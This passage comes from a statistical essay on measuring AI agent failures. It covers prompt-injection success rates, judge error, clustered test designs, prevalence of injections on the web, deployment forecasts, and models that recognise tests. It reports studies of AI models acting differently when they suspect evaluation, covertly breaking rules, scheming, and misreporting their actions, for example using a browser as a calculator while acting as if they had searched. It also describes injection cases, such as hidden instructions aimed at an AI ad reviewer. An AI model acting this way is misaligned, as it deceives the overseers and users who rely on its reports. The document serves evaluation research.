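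That rise is much smaller than the formula predicts if the average is used for p. With p = 0.57 and K = 25, the chance of at least one success is practically 100%. The formula is right, but it applies to one task with one success probability. NIST's five tasks had very different probabilities, and some attacks must have failed nearly every time.

The invented invoice test has the same feature. Of the ten task variants, one failed in all ten runs, another in nine runs, another in seven and another in four, while the other six never failed. The same 100 runs therefore support several different rates.

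| What the testers count | Result in the invented test |
|---|---|
| Runs that failed | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Variants that failed at least once in ten runs | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Variants that failed in most of their runs | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Variants that failed in every run | 1 of 10 (10%) |

With the average of 30%, the formula predicts that 97% of variants will fail at least once in ten runs, but only 40% did.

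Applying the formula to each variant separately is better, but still risky when there are only a few runs. A variant with no failures in ten runs gets an estimated p of zero, so the formula predicts it will never fail. If its true failure rate is 3%, it has an 84% chance of failing at least once in 60 runs. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) measured the errors from this sort of extrapolation. When the researchers used ten trials per task to predict a measure of repeated success over 60, the simple calculation was off by about 12 points on average. A method that first estimated how success rates were spread across tasks was off by about 5 points.

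Which rate to report depends on whether the attacker can keep trying. If a stranger can send the firm's agent a new email every morning at no cost, the success rate over repeated attempts reflects the danger better than the rate for a single attempt. The single-attempt rate is the better guide if the first attempt raises an alarm and the firm blocks the sender. A rate for repeated attempts means little unless the report also gives the number of attempts, since enough attempts will push the rate close to 100% for any task where the attack can succeed at all.

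### Denominators

Even a rate for single attempts depends on what counts as an attempt. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public attack competition, the same 8,648 successes are 3.2% of chats but 12.8% of submissions. Readers can choose between such figures only if the report defines the denominator.

Sometimes the denominator is unclear even when a paper states it. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 35 agent tasks, both with the agent working alone and with a simulated user taking part. The attack success rate was 26.9% without the user and 41.1% with the user. The paper describes five runs of every task for every model, which would make 2,450 runs in each setting, but it reports 1,960. That total would fit 28 tasks with five runs each, or 35 tasks with four runs each.

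Some of the 35 tasks are controls with no attack to resist, such as sending a harmless internal announcement. Aleksandrov and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the agent breaks one of the conditions set for the task, and their attack success rate (ASR) is the share of runs that did not pass. If the totals include the controls, an agent that botched the announcement would raise the ASR. This makes it hard to say exactly what 26.9% and 41.1% are percentages of, though it doesn't make the rise between them wrong.

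### Whether the tasks measure the right thing

Even when the estimand is clear, a measurement can be invalid because the listed goals are not the ones the testers meant to include. Chu and colleagues' 160 requests were supposed to break the usage policies of large AI companies, but one of them asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the list's ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy at the time. They found that answering would clearly break the policy for one request, clearly would not for two, and was borderline for seven. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented them as a failure of the models despite OpenAI's explicit ban, but answering a permitted question is not a failure.

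The success rate also depends on how difficult the listed goals are. A higher rate for adult content than for hate speech may only mean that the adult-content requests on the list were easier. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the comparison would be meaningful if both sets of requests matched what people send to a deployed system. Few test sets have any link to real use, and reweighting results to fit that use requires data from outside the test.

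### What judge errors do to the rate

The other way to lose validity is through the judge, because a rate depends on every verdict, including the ones nobody reads.

Let a be the true success probability. The judge correctly flags some of the successful attacks, and the share it flags is its true positive rate (TPR). It also wrongly flags some of the attacks that failed, and that share is its false positive rate (FPR). Successful attacks make up a of all runs and failed ones make up 1 − a, so on average the measured rate will be:

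expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems appear different. In their example, attacks succeed against each system half the time and the judge gives the right verdict on 80% of runs for each, yet the expected measured ASR is 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. Reporting only that the judge is 80% accurate on both systems would leave out this difference in error rates.

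This happens with real judges. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 jailbreak paper by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, in which a rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. At least one judge must have been badly wrong about at least one model.

False positives distort the measured success rate most when successful attacks are rare. Suppose an attack succeeds in 1% of runs, and a judge catches 95% of successful attacks but wrongly flags 5% of failed ones. The measured rate will be about 6%, and most of the reported successes will be false positives. Programs that check the system's state are less prone to false positives than models that read transcripts, but they can only catch outcomes that someone thought to check for.

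If the testers know the judge's error rates, they can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The judge's error rates have to come from human verdicts on runs of the same system under the same kind of attack. Using rates measured on another model would bring back the problem in the example. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and attack method.

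In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against running statistical tests on a judge model's raw verdicts. Researchers often check that the judge agrees well with a few human raters and then treat its scores as if people had given them. In Arawjo's simulations, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was greatest when agreement was "almost perfect". The risk was lower for yes-or-no verdicts, which attack tests usually use, but it did not disappear.

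Arawjo's remedy, prediction-powered inference, keeps the judge model but uses a sample of human verdicts to estimate its bias and subtract it. Suppose a judge model had produced the 30% in the invoice test, and a person then read 25 of the 100 runs, chosen at random, and found two false alarms and no missed failures. The judge would have overcounted failures by 8 percentage points in the sample, so the corrected estimate would be 22%. With only 25 human verdicts, that correction is uncertain by roughly ten points either way, and the reported interval would have to include that uncertainty.

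NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from a network of nine countries and the European Union, also advises evaluators to validate automatic scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. It does not cover attack testing, agent evaluations or the interpretation of results, although it notes that its practices apply to many agent evaluations too. Evaluators of agent attacks therefore need methods from other sources as well.

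### A hundred runs of ten tasks

Even with the right tasks and a perfect judge, the 30% in the invented test would be uncertain, because another set of runs would have given a somewhat different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of the ranges calculated this way should contain the true value. According to a count that Arawjo cites, only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

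The usual calculation treats the 100 runs as independent:

30% ± 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) = about 21% to 39%

But the runs come from only ten variants, and results within a variant are very similar, so the runs are not independent evidence about office jobs in general. For a claim about office jobs of this kind, the unit of analysis is the variant. Four variants had failure rates of 100%, 90%, 70% and 40%, and the other six had 0%. The mean is still 30%, and the standard deviation is about 42 points. Dividing by the square root of ten gives a standard error of 13.2 points. With only ten values, the right multiplier is 2.26 (from the t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom), so the interval is 30% ± 30 points, or about 0% to 60%.

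NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the larger population of similar questions. Each needs its own interval. For the invented agent, the interval for the failure rate on these ten variants is about 25% to 35%, and the only uncertainty comes from how the agent varies between runs of the same variant. The failure rate on similar office jobs is somewhere between 0% and 60%. The usual interval of 21% to 39% is too wide for the ten variants and far too narrow for anything beyond them.

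Running the same variants more often barely reduces the uncertainty. If the testers ran each of the ten variants 100 times instead of ten, the standard error for similar jobs would fall only from 13.2 points to about 13.0. Nearly all of the uncertainty is about which variants happened to be in the test, and repeat runs don't reduce that. If the testers instead wrote 100 variants and ran each one once, the standard error would be about 4.8 points with the same number of runs as the original test, assuming the new variants differed as much as the old ones. Writing another 90 realistic tasks is much harder than rerunning existing ones, which is probably why tests so often have few tasks and many runs.

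Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on real results from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants with different names and numbers. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small model's score varied from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The 95% intervals calculated as if the problems were independent were about as wide in both designs, and in the second they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

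Survey statisticians have long had a formula for this, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of results from each source, and ρ measures how alike results from the same source are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different sources) to 1 (identical). The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. In Qiu's data ρ was about 0.74, and the invented invoice results happen to give almost the same value. With ten runs per variant, the design effect is about 7.7, so the 100 runs estimate the success rate about as precisely as 13 independent runs would.

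The effect can be smaller. Qiu also analysed results from SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix bugs from 12 software repositories. Tasks from the same repository had a ρ of only about 0.04. Choosing 40 tasks from two repositories rather than at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 points to 9.0, a modest but noticeable increase. Ten rewordings of a single planted email are probably more like variants of a template, while ten different jobs in one mailbox may be closer to tasks from one repository. Testers can only find out by examining their own results for each variant.

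Aleksandrov and colleagues compared the 1,960 runs in each of the two settings using Fisher's exact test, which assumes independent runs, and found a significant rise in attack success. But the runs came from at most 35 tasks, grouped into eight domains, and the change ranged from a rise of 59 percentage points in one domain to a fall of 3 in another. A rough calculation that treats the eight domains as the units gives an average rise of 17 points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 33. The attack success rate probably did rise, but the size of the rise is far less certain than it would be with 1,960 independent runs per setting.

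No method works well with very few variants. The interval of 0% to 60% is rough because the t method works best when the values are spread in a bell shape, and six of these ten are zero. A common alternative is the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole variants at random from the test and recalculates the rate. In Qiu's design with ten templates, the cluster bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals in general for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, and evalstats, the software that accompanies the paper, does not report statistics for fewer than 15. If a variant counts as an item, the invented test is too small for evalstats.

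Qiu found that widening the ordinary interval using an estimate of ρ from earlier results on similar tasks brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% for the mathematics problems. Coverage was lower for the chance of at least one success in 16 tries, at 85% in one clustered design and 76% in another. An interval that is sound for single attempts therefore can't be assumed to be sound for repeated ones.

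### When nothing fails

A test with no failures at all needs a different calculation, because the usual formula gives an interval of exactly 0% to 0%. The formula for repeated tries supplies one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 95% gives the failure rate that the test would very probably have revealed:

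1 − (1 − p)^n = 0.95, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

Under the rule of three, if n runs produce no failures, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so 100 clean runs give a bound of about 3%. Wang and Mannby recorded 180 clean runs for one kind of forgery, which gives a bound of 1.7%, close to the 2% they calculated. Testers need about 300 clean runs to claim a rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to claim a rate below 0.1%.

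A bound of 3% applies to a single attempt. If the true rate were 3% and an attacker could send 100 messages, each with an independent chance of working, the probability of at least one success would be about 95%.

The rule also holds only if the judge catches every failure. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. Inconclusive runs don't belong in n.

Most importantly, the runs have to be independent draws from the population the claim is about. Suppose the invented firm tests its new filter by running the ten variants ten times each, and the agent never forwards an invoice. For those ten variants and those messages, the firm can put the average failure rate below about 3%. For similar office jobs, it has ten independent observations, not 100. The approximation 3/n is a little crude for so few observations, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of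 26%, so the planted message could still work in as many as a quarter of such jobs. To bring that limit down to 3%, the firm would need to test about 100 different jobs without a failure.

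## Estimating how common a failure is across deployed systems

In the invented invoice test, one agent failed 30% of the time when a hostile message was already in its mailbox. People who ask how common the failure is usually want to know how often it happens across all the email agents that firms use, on ordinary days. Many of those agents have different permissions, and most days may bring no hostile message. More test runs can't answer that question, because the test doesn't measure what permissions deployed agents have or how often they receive hostile messages.

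### Three quantities called prevalence

"Prevalence" can mean the share of deployed systems that are susceptible, the share of sessions that fail, or the share of web pages or messages that carry an attack. These shares can differ widely. For example, every deployed email agent could be susceptible, yet hardly any sessions would fail if few attackers had tried.

To estimate how common a failure is across deployed systems, researchers need a sampling frame. This is a list of the population, or something that works like one, from which they can draw members with a known chance of selection.

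| Quantity | Sampling frame it needs |
|---|---|
| Share of systems that are susceptible | A register of the systems in use, with the harness and permissions of each |
| Share of sessions that fail | Session logs from those systems, including the sessions in which nothing went wrong |
| Share of pages or messages that carry an attack | A crawl of the web, or the incoming mail of a sample of users |

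A benchmark has no sampling frame. Its designers write the tasks or choose difficult ones, so a failure rate on 400 benchmark cases describes only those cases. Even the interval of 0% to 60% for the invented agent in similar office jobs is valid only if the ten variants were drawn at random from all such jobs, and they were not. Some evaluators state this limit, including the organisers of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, who write that their results are not real-world attack frequencies.

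Other papers use "prevalence" for a rate inside a simulation. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports, under the heading "Prevalence", that 12.58% of 2,583 emails between trading agents were misaligned, with a 95% interval of 8.9% to 16.6%. The interval covers chance variation within that simulation and doesn't extend to agents that trade for real companies. The paper also calls the figure comparable to the 8.7% and 13.0% rates of covert action by two OpenAI models in tests designed to tempt them into breaking rules. Those rates were measured across a set of tests rather than as a share of emails, so the closeness may be a coincidence.

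### From a laboratory rate to an expected frequency

Someone who knows what the population looks like can reweight laboratory results to fit it. They divide the deployed agents into types, multiply three numbers for each type, and add up the results:

expected share of sessions that fail = Σ (population share × exposure × failure rate given exposure)

The population share is the proportion of all sessions that agents of this type handle. Exposure is the proportion of those sessions in which the agent encounters the attack. A test with a planted message measures the failure rate given exposure.

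Suppose that the invented email agent is one of many on the market, and that they come in three types.

| Type of agent (invented) | Population share | Failure rate given exposure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends email without approval | 10% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Needs a person's approval to send | 60% | 3% | 1.8% |
| Can only read email | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| All agents | 100% | | 4.8% |

These agents fail in 4.8% of exposed sessions, less than a sixth of the 30% rate in the original test. That is 4.8 failures per million sessions if one session in 10,000 contains the attack, and 480 if one in 100 does.

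Only the failure rates came from the laboratory. The 3% is from a second invented test, in which a person had to approve each email, and the 0% follows from the permissions. The population shares and the exposure are assumptions here. In a real estimate, the shares would have to come from a survey of firms or from vendors' records, and the exposure from mail logs.

Testing more variants would not help much. Even if the true rate for the agents without approval could be anywhere from 0% to 60%, the total would be between 1.8% and 7.8% of exposed sessions, a factor of about four. The two guesses about exposure differ by a factor of 100, so a team with a limited budget should probably spend it on the mail logs.

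Exposure may also differ between types of agent. Firms might give the most freedom to agents that answer customers, and those agents read the most mail from strangers. If they encountered the attack in one session in 1,000 and all other agents in one in 10,000, the expected rate would rise from 4.8 to 31.8 failures per million sessions. An average exposure for the whole market would not account for this difference between types.

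The three kinds of prevalence also differ widely in the invented market. If every agent handles the same number of sessions, 70% of the systems are susceptible. With exposure at one in 10,000, 0.01% of sessions contain an attack and 0.00048% of sessions fail. A writer could call any of these figures "the prevalence of invoice forwarding", but the largest is about 146,000 times the smallest.

### Attacks on the public web

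Several groups have looked for real attacks, mostly on web pages because anyone can crawl those. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, April 2026) gives the most useful count. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions". Security tutorials contain the same phrases, so two reviewers grouped similar matches and inspected pages where the grouping didn't show whether the injection was real. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections.

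Those 12,075 injections were on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages (about 8 per million) and 285 of 24.8 million hosts (about 11 per million). Khodayari and colleagues call the practice "widespread", and it does exist in many places, but these rates are several orders of magnitude too low to be a sizeable fraction of the web.

About 81% of the Common Crawl total consists of instructions that operators put on their own sites. For these, the number of hosts is a better guide than the number of pages to how many people do this, because one operator can put the same instruction on every page. One template in the collection covers 548 pages of a single host. On a job board, the number of pages is the better guide because many strangers post under one host name.

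The study's abstract gives larger figures, 15.3K injections on 11.7K pages, alongside the same 1.2 billion URLs. The team found the extra cases by querying Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, for pages that already matched an injection phrase. This kind of search finds more examples but provides no denominator for a rate. It added only about 2,000 pages but 1,757 hosts, so dividing the combined 2,042 hosts by 24.8 million would give a rate seven times too high. The body of the paper separates the sources and bases its prevalence estimate on Common Crawl alone.

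Some of these injections are not attacks in the usual sense. In the combined collection, where an injection can belong to more than one group, 4,093 try to protect personal or copyrighted material and 3,096 try to expose automated visitors, for instance by asking any AI to include a certain word in its reply. The largest group, 8,894, tries to disrupt the AI, mostly by making it produce nonsense. Only 13 try to extract secrets or hidden instructions, so a claim about how common data theft is would have to start from those 13.

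The share of pages also differs from the exposure in the formula, because agents don't visit pages at random. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains, where much ordinary browsing presumably happens, and more common on some job and shopping sites. Nearly half of the Common Crawl injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. An agent that receives only the page's text doesn't receive these injections. The study gives no exposure figure for the invented email agent, because a web crawl contains no mailboxes.

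Other gaps in coverage make the count too low. The search could miss disguised instructions, unfamiliar wordings, languages other than English and text inside images. Common Crawl has few pages that require a login, and a hostile site can show its injection only to AI agents while serving the crawler a harmless page. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their result as a lower bound on explicit text injections.

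To measure how well these injections work, they also picked 100 distinct ones at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, giving each model every page in four formats, for 5,200 runs in all. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text (8% for small models) and 1.1% on HTML, the page's source code. The HTML rate is lower partly because a fifth of those runs ended in errors, mostly when a page was too long for the model.

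These success rates are much lower than the 81% that NIST reached with an attack it had developed against one model. Multiplying the frequency of today's web injections by NIST's success rate would combine two different kinds of attacker. Even the 3.9% may not match the success rate across all injections on the web, because each distinct wording counted once in the experiment, whereas one template appears 3,504 times on the web. The models also only wrote summaries, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent with tools would have done next.

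Google published its own scan of Common Crawl in the same month. It searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model classify the intent of each match, and had people review the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a small number of injections aimed at stealing data or deleting files, most of which looked like experiments. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so this figure can't be used to estimate how common malicious injections are. It is some evidence that they are increasing, though Google didn't state whether it had adjusted for the size of each monthly archive.

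*Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, a Help Net Security news report on this scan and one by the security company Forcepoint, calls the 32% increase a "sharp uptick" and says the web is "slowly but surely filling up" with traps. It also reports that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find instructions for a complete PayPal payment, written for agents that can spend money, which shows that such pages exist, however rare they are.

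The strongest wording came from the security company Palo Alto Networks. In *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, its research team, Unit 42, concluded from the company's telemetry that attackers are "actively" weaponising the technique. The team identified 22 ways of constructing such attacks and described a scam advertisement for "military glasses" that contained hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to approve it. It called this the first reported case of its kind, but said it knew of no confirmed success against a deployed ad checker. Unit 42 rated severity by the attacker's intent, so an attack it rated "critical" may never have worked. As Khodayari and colleagues point out, neither Google nor Unit 42 estimated how common injections are on the web.

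### Susceptible systems

Counting susceptible systems is harder, because a crawler can read a page but usually not the software behind it. Ready-made chatbot plugins, which small businesses often add to their websites, are an exception because each one leaves a recognisable trace in the page's code. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) looked for 17 of these plugins in the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl and found them on 10,417 websites.

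Eight of the plugins, used by about 8,000 of the sites, accepted the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking whether anyone had altered it. An attacker could therefore forge earlier messages, including ones that appeared to come from the site's developer, which made unwanted behaviour three to eight times as likely in the team's experiments. Fifteen plugins could also read website content without separating the owner's text from customers' reviews. About 13% of a random sample of e-commerce sites had already exposed their chatbots to such outside text.

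Kaya and colleagues found that conversation history could be forged on roughly 77% of sites using the 17 chatbot plugins they studied. They left out the larger commercial platforms, such as Zendesk and Intercom, because they expected fewer of these problems there. They also left out plugins with very few installations and some they couldn't test. Applying the 77% figure to all website chatbots would therefore almost certainly exaggerate the problem.

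Some sites in the frame had traces of a chatbot plugin but no working chatbot. When the team visited 200 of the sites, 195 were online, 162 showed a chatbot and only 125 had one that answered. Many of the others had run out of credit with the company that supplied the model. If 62.5% held for the whole list, about 6,500 of the 10,417 sites had a chatbot that anyone could attack.

Such numbers also go out of date quickly. By April 2025 the plugins were on 17,474 sites. The maker of the most widely used plugin fixed critical problems after the researchers reported them, and a fix like that can remove a failure from thousands of systems when they update.

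A study of downloadable models found a similar gap between defective components and components in use. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examined 16,977 models on the platform Hugging Face that a security scanner had flagged, many because loading them could run hidden code. It found references to 3,757 of them (22.1%) in public software projects. A flagged model that nobody loads poses little practical risk, so the count of flagged models overstates the danger. But the 22.1% may be too low because it excludes companies' private projects.

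### Reported failures

Researchers can also start from failures that users have reported. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected 16,586 public user reports from the GitHub pages of 13 models and coding tools. Three language models narrowed these down to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures. None of the 547 involved an attacker. In one, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database without warning about the price, and the developer received a bill for $2,400 six months later.

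The 547 failures are good evidence that such things happen in real work, which no laboratory test can provide. But they have no denominator. Dividing 547 by 16,586 gives 3.3%, which is the share of issues that were confirmed safety failures and depends on how many people wrote in about anything else. To get a failure rate, one would need the number of sessions, and the reports don't contain it:

number of reports = sessions × failure rate × share noticed × share reported

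If, hypothetically, one failure in 100 led to a public report, the 547 reports would represent 54,700 failures. That would be a failure rate of about 0.5% over 10 million sessions or about 5 per million over 10 billion, and the reports are equally consistent with both rates.

Selective reporting also affects the proportions within the collection. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures, nearly 60%, as high or critical in severity, and they conclude that failures of coding agents are "often severe". People are more likely to report a deleted database than a clumsy change of variable names, so the proportion of severe failures among all failures is probably lower. Over 65% of the reported failures happened during bug fixing or setup and configuration. Those tasks may be dangerous, or developers may give agents a lot of them. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need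 to know how many sessions of each kind went well.

Failures that nobody notices also go unreported. The developer with the $2,400 bill noticed the problem only because the bill arrived, but an agent that quietly forwards an invoice may leave no such trace. A rise in reports can therefore mean more failures, more users or better detection.

### Rates from real traffic

Developers have session logs that outside researchers lack, but to estimate how common a failure is, someone still has to define it and check the logs for it. The figures companies routinely collect, such as clicks, delays and completed tasks, mostly show whether a product serves the company's purposes. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that such telemetry doesn't validate alignment claims based on benchmarks.

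OpenAI has published the most detailed attempt to estimate how common failures are in deployment. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four versions of GPT-5. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team used the rates of misbehaviour as forecasts and compared them with the rates in real conversations after the new model's release.

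This method has a sampling frame, which a benchmark lacks. The difference is clearest in a comparison with "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that OpenAI selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. The table gives failures per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4.

| Misbehaviour | Challenging Prompts | Forecast from simulated deployment | Observed in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21,000 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
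| Graphic violence | 16,900 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6,700 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Calculator hacking | not tested | 1.7 | 35.2 |

On the selected prompts, the failure rate was about 1,200 times the rate in use for graphic violence and about 60 times for sexual content. The selected prompts produced no failures for non-violent wrongdoing, although failures did occur in use. No single conversion factor could therefore turn the first column into the last. Williams and colleagues tried a separate conversion for each category, fitted to data from three earlier models. This worked well for graphic violence (a forecast of 12.1) and badly for non-violent wrongdoing (0.7). A laboratory rate can help forecast a real one, but only after somebody has measured real rates to calibrate it against.

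The simulated deployments generally gave rates within a factor of two to five of those observed. When a misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common in use, the simulations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. In the categories that both methods covered, the simulations were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the Challenging Prompts.

But the method did not pass its main test. Before checking the outcomes, the team predicted that its forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model. They were more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but not on average, and the statistical test did not support the prediction (p = 0.66). This is partly because many rates hardly changed, which made the no-change assumption hard to beat. The team also improved its method after the model's release, though before anyone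 looked at the results, so the forecasts were not made entirely in advance.

The worst forecast, for "calculator hacking", was 21 times too low. In this failure, the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. This is discouraging for forecasts about agents, because an agent's behaviour depends on files, websites and other systems that a simulation has to imitate.

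They made some progress on this problem using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. A language model imitated the tools, with access to the original code and records of earlier tool responses. Another model, asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones, did no better than guessing. When the simulator lacked the code and records, that model mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. Re-running the same model in the full simulator also gave misbehaviour rates similar to the real ones. However, OpenAI's employees are not typical users, and realistic sessions don't guarantee accurate forecasts for a new model.

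The ChatGPT study also covers a narrower population than "AI use", because it left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. None of its 20 categories is prompt injection, so it doesn't give the exposure or failure rate needed for the invented email agent. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million.

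People outside OpenAI can use part of the method. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's recent traffic with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is surprisingly good for ordinary chat. Their study includes no comparable test for agents.

OpenAI has also released figures from monitoring its own coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company monitored tens of millions of internal sessions over five months, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 reached the moderate level, but many of those were deliberate attempts by staff to provoke the agents, so it is hard to calculate a failure rate from them. The monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, which is reassuring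 about failures that people notice but doesn't show how many others it missed. If it caught every case at the highest level, the rule of three would put the rate of such cases below 0.3 per million sessions, even assuming only 10 million sessions. That estimate would apply only to OpenAI's staff working under OpenAI's controls.

### When the model recognises the test

The reweighting formula assumes that an agent behaves in a test as it would in the same situation at work. A model that recognises the test may not. If it does so in a share r of runs, the measured rate is a mixture:

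measured rate = r × (failure rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − r) × (failure rate when it doesn't)

Suppose the invented email agent recognised the test in half of its runs. Its overall failure rate would be 30% whether it failed in 10% of those runs and 50% of the others, or the reverse. The first could happen if the agent behaved more carefully when it suspected a test, and the second if it assumed the invoice and the stranger were fake and saw no harm in complying. If the agent takes its real work to be real, the relevant failure rate would be 50% in the first case and 10% in the second.

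When asked, GPT-5.2 could usually tell conventional tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2's test runs and real conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked which were tests. It classified at least 98.9% of the runs in every conventional test set as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The format often revealed the test, for example through an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Without being asked, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs on alignment tests and in 0.018% of real conversations. In the simulated deployments, all the measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

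The evidence that recognising a test hides a model's failures is stronger than the evidence that it creates them. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that models' awareness of being evaluated had already influenced the results of alignment tests. In the clearest experiment, as summarised by the reference site Longterm Wiki, researchers suppressed a pattern of activity inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) that distinguished tests from conversations. The share of runs in which the model mentioned a test fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Changing a model's internal activity may have other effects too, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but the original score of zero was clearly too optimistic.

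A 2025 experiment on training models not to scheme is harder to interpret. Longterm Wiki reports that the training cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%, while the share of runs in which the model showed awareness of the test rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. If both figures describe the same tests, the two-point rise in awareness is too small to explain the whole drop in rule-breaking. It could explain more if the model often recognised a test without writing that down.

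The evidence for the opposite bias is mostly indirect. A model that thinks a scenario is fictional may play the villain, like the actor in Summerfield and colleagues' comparison. The cybersecurity incidents Anthropic described in 2026 fit this explanation, since the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation. But nobody ran the same tasks with models that believed the targets were real, so we can't tell from the incidents how much the belief mattered.

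Sorting runs by whether the model mentioned being tested won't show which way the bias runs either. Models may be more likely to mention a test when a scenario is extreme, and extreme scenarios may produce more failures anyway. Testers need to keep the task the same and change only how realistic it looks. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) takes this kind of approach. It matches ordinary and more realistic versions of automated audits and compares each model's scores on 22 kinds of misbehaviour. Separate results for each model help because two models may recognise the same test at different rates, which would bias their scores by different amounts.

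## Comparing models and model families

Suppose the testers in the invented invoice example replace model A with model B and change nothing else. They run the same ten task variants ten times each, and 18 of the 100 runs fail, compared with 30 for model A. Saying that model B is safer could mean any of three things.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The agent did worse with model A than with model B on these tasks | The same tasks, attacks and harness for both models, and several runs of each task |
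| Model A is more vulnerable than model B | All of that, plus many different tasks, attacks that don't favour either model, and more than one harness |
| Model A's family is more vulnerable than model B's | All of that, plus several models from each family |

### Pairing the results by task

The totals hide how differently the two models failed.

| Variant (invented) | Model A, failures in 10 runs | Model B, failures in 10 runs | Difference |
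|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 7 | −7 |
| 6 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 18 | 12 |

A tester who treats all 200 runs as independent would divide the gap of 12 points by its standard error:

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 100) = about 6.0 points

The gap is about two standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.045. If the models were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4.5% of the time. Many journals would accept that as a significant difference.

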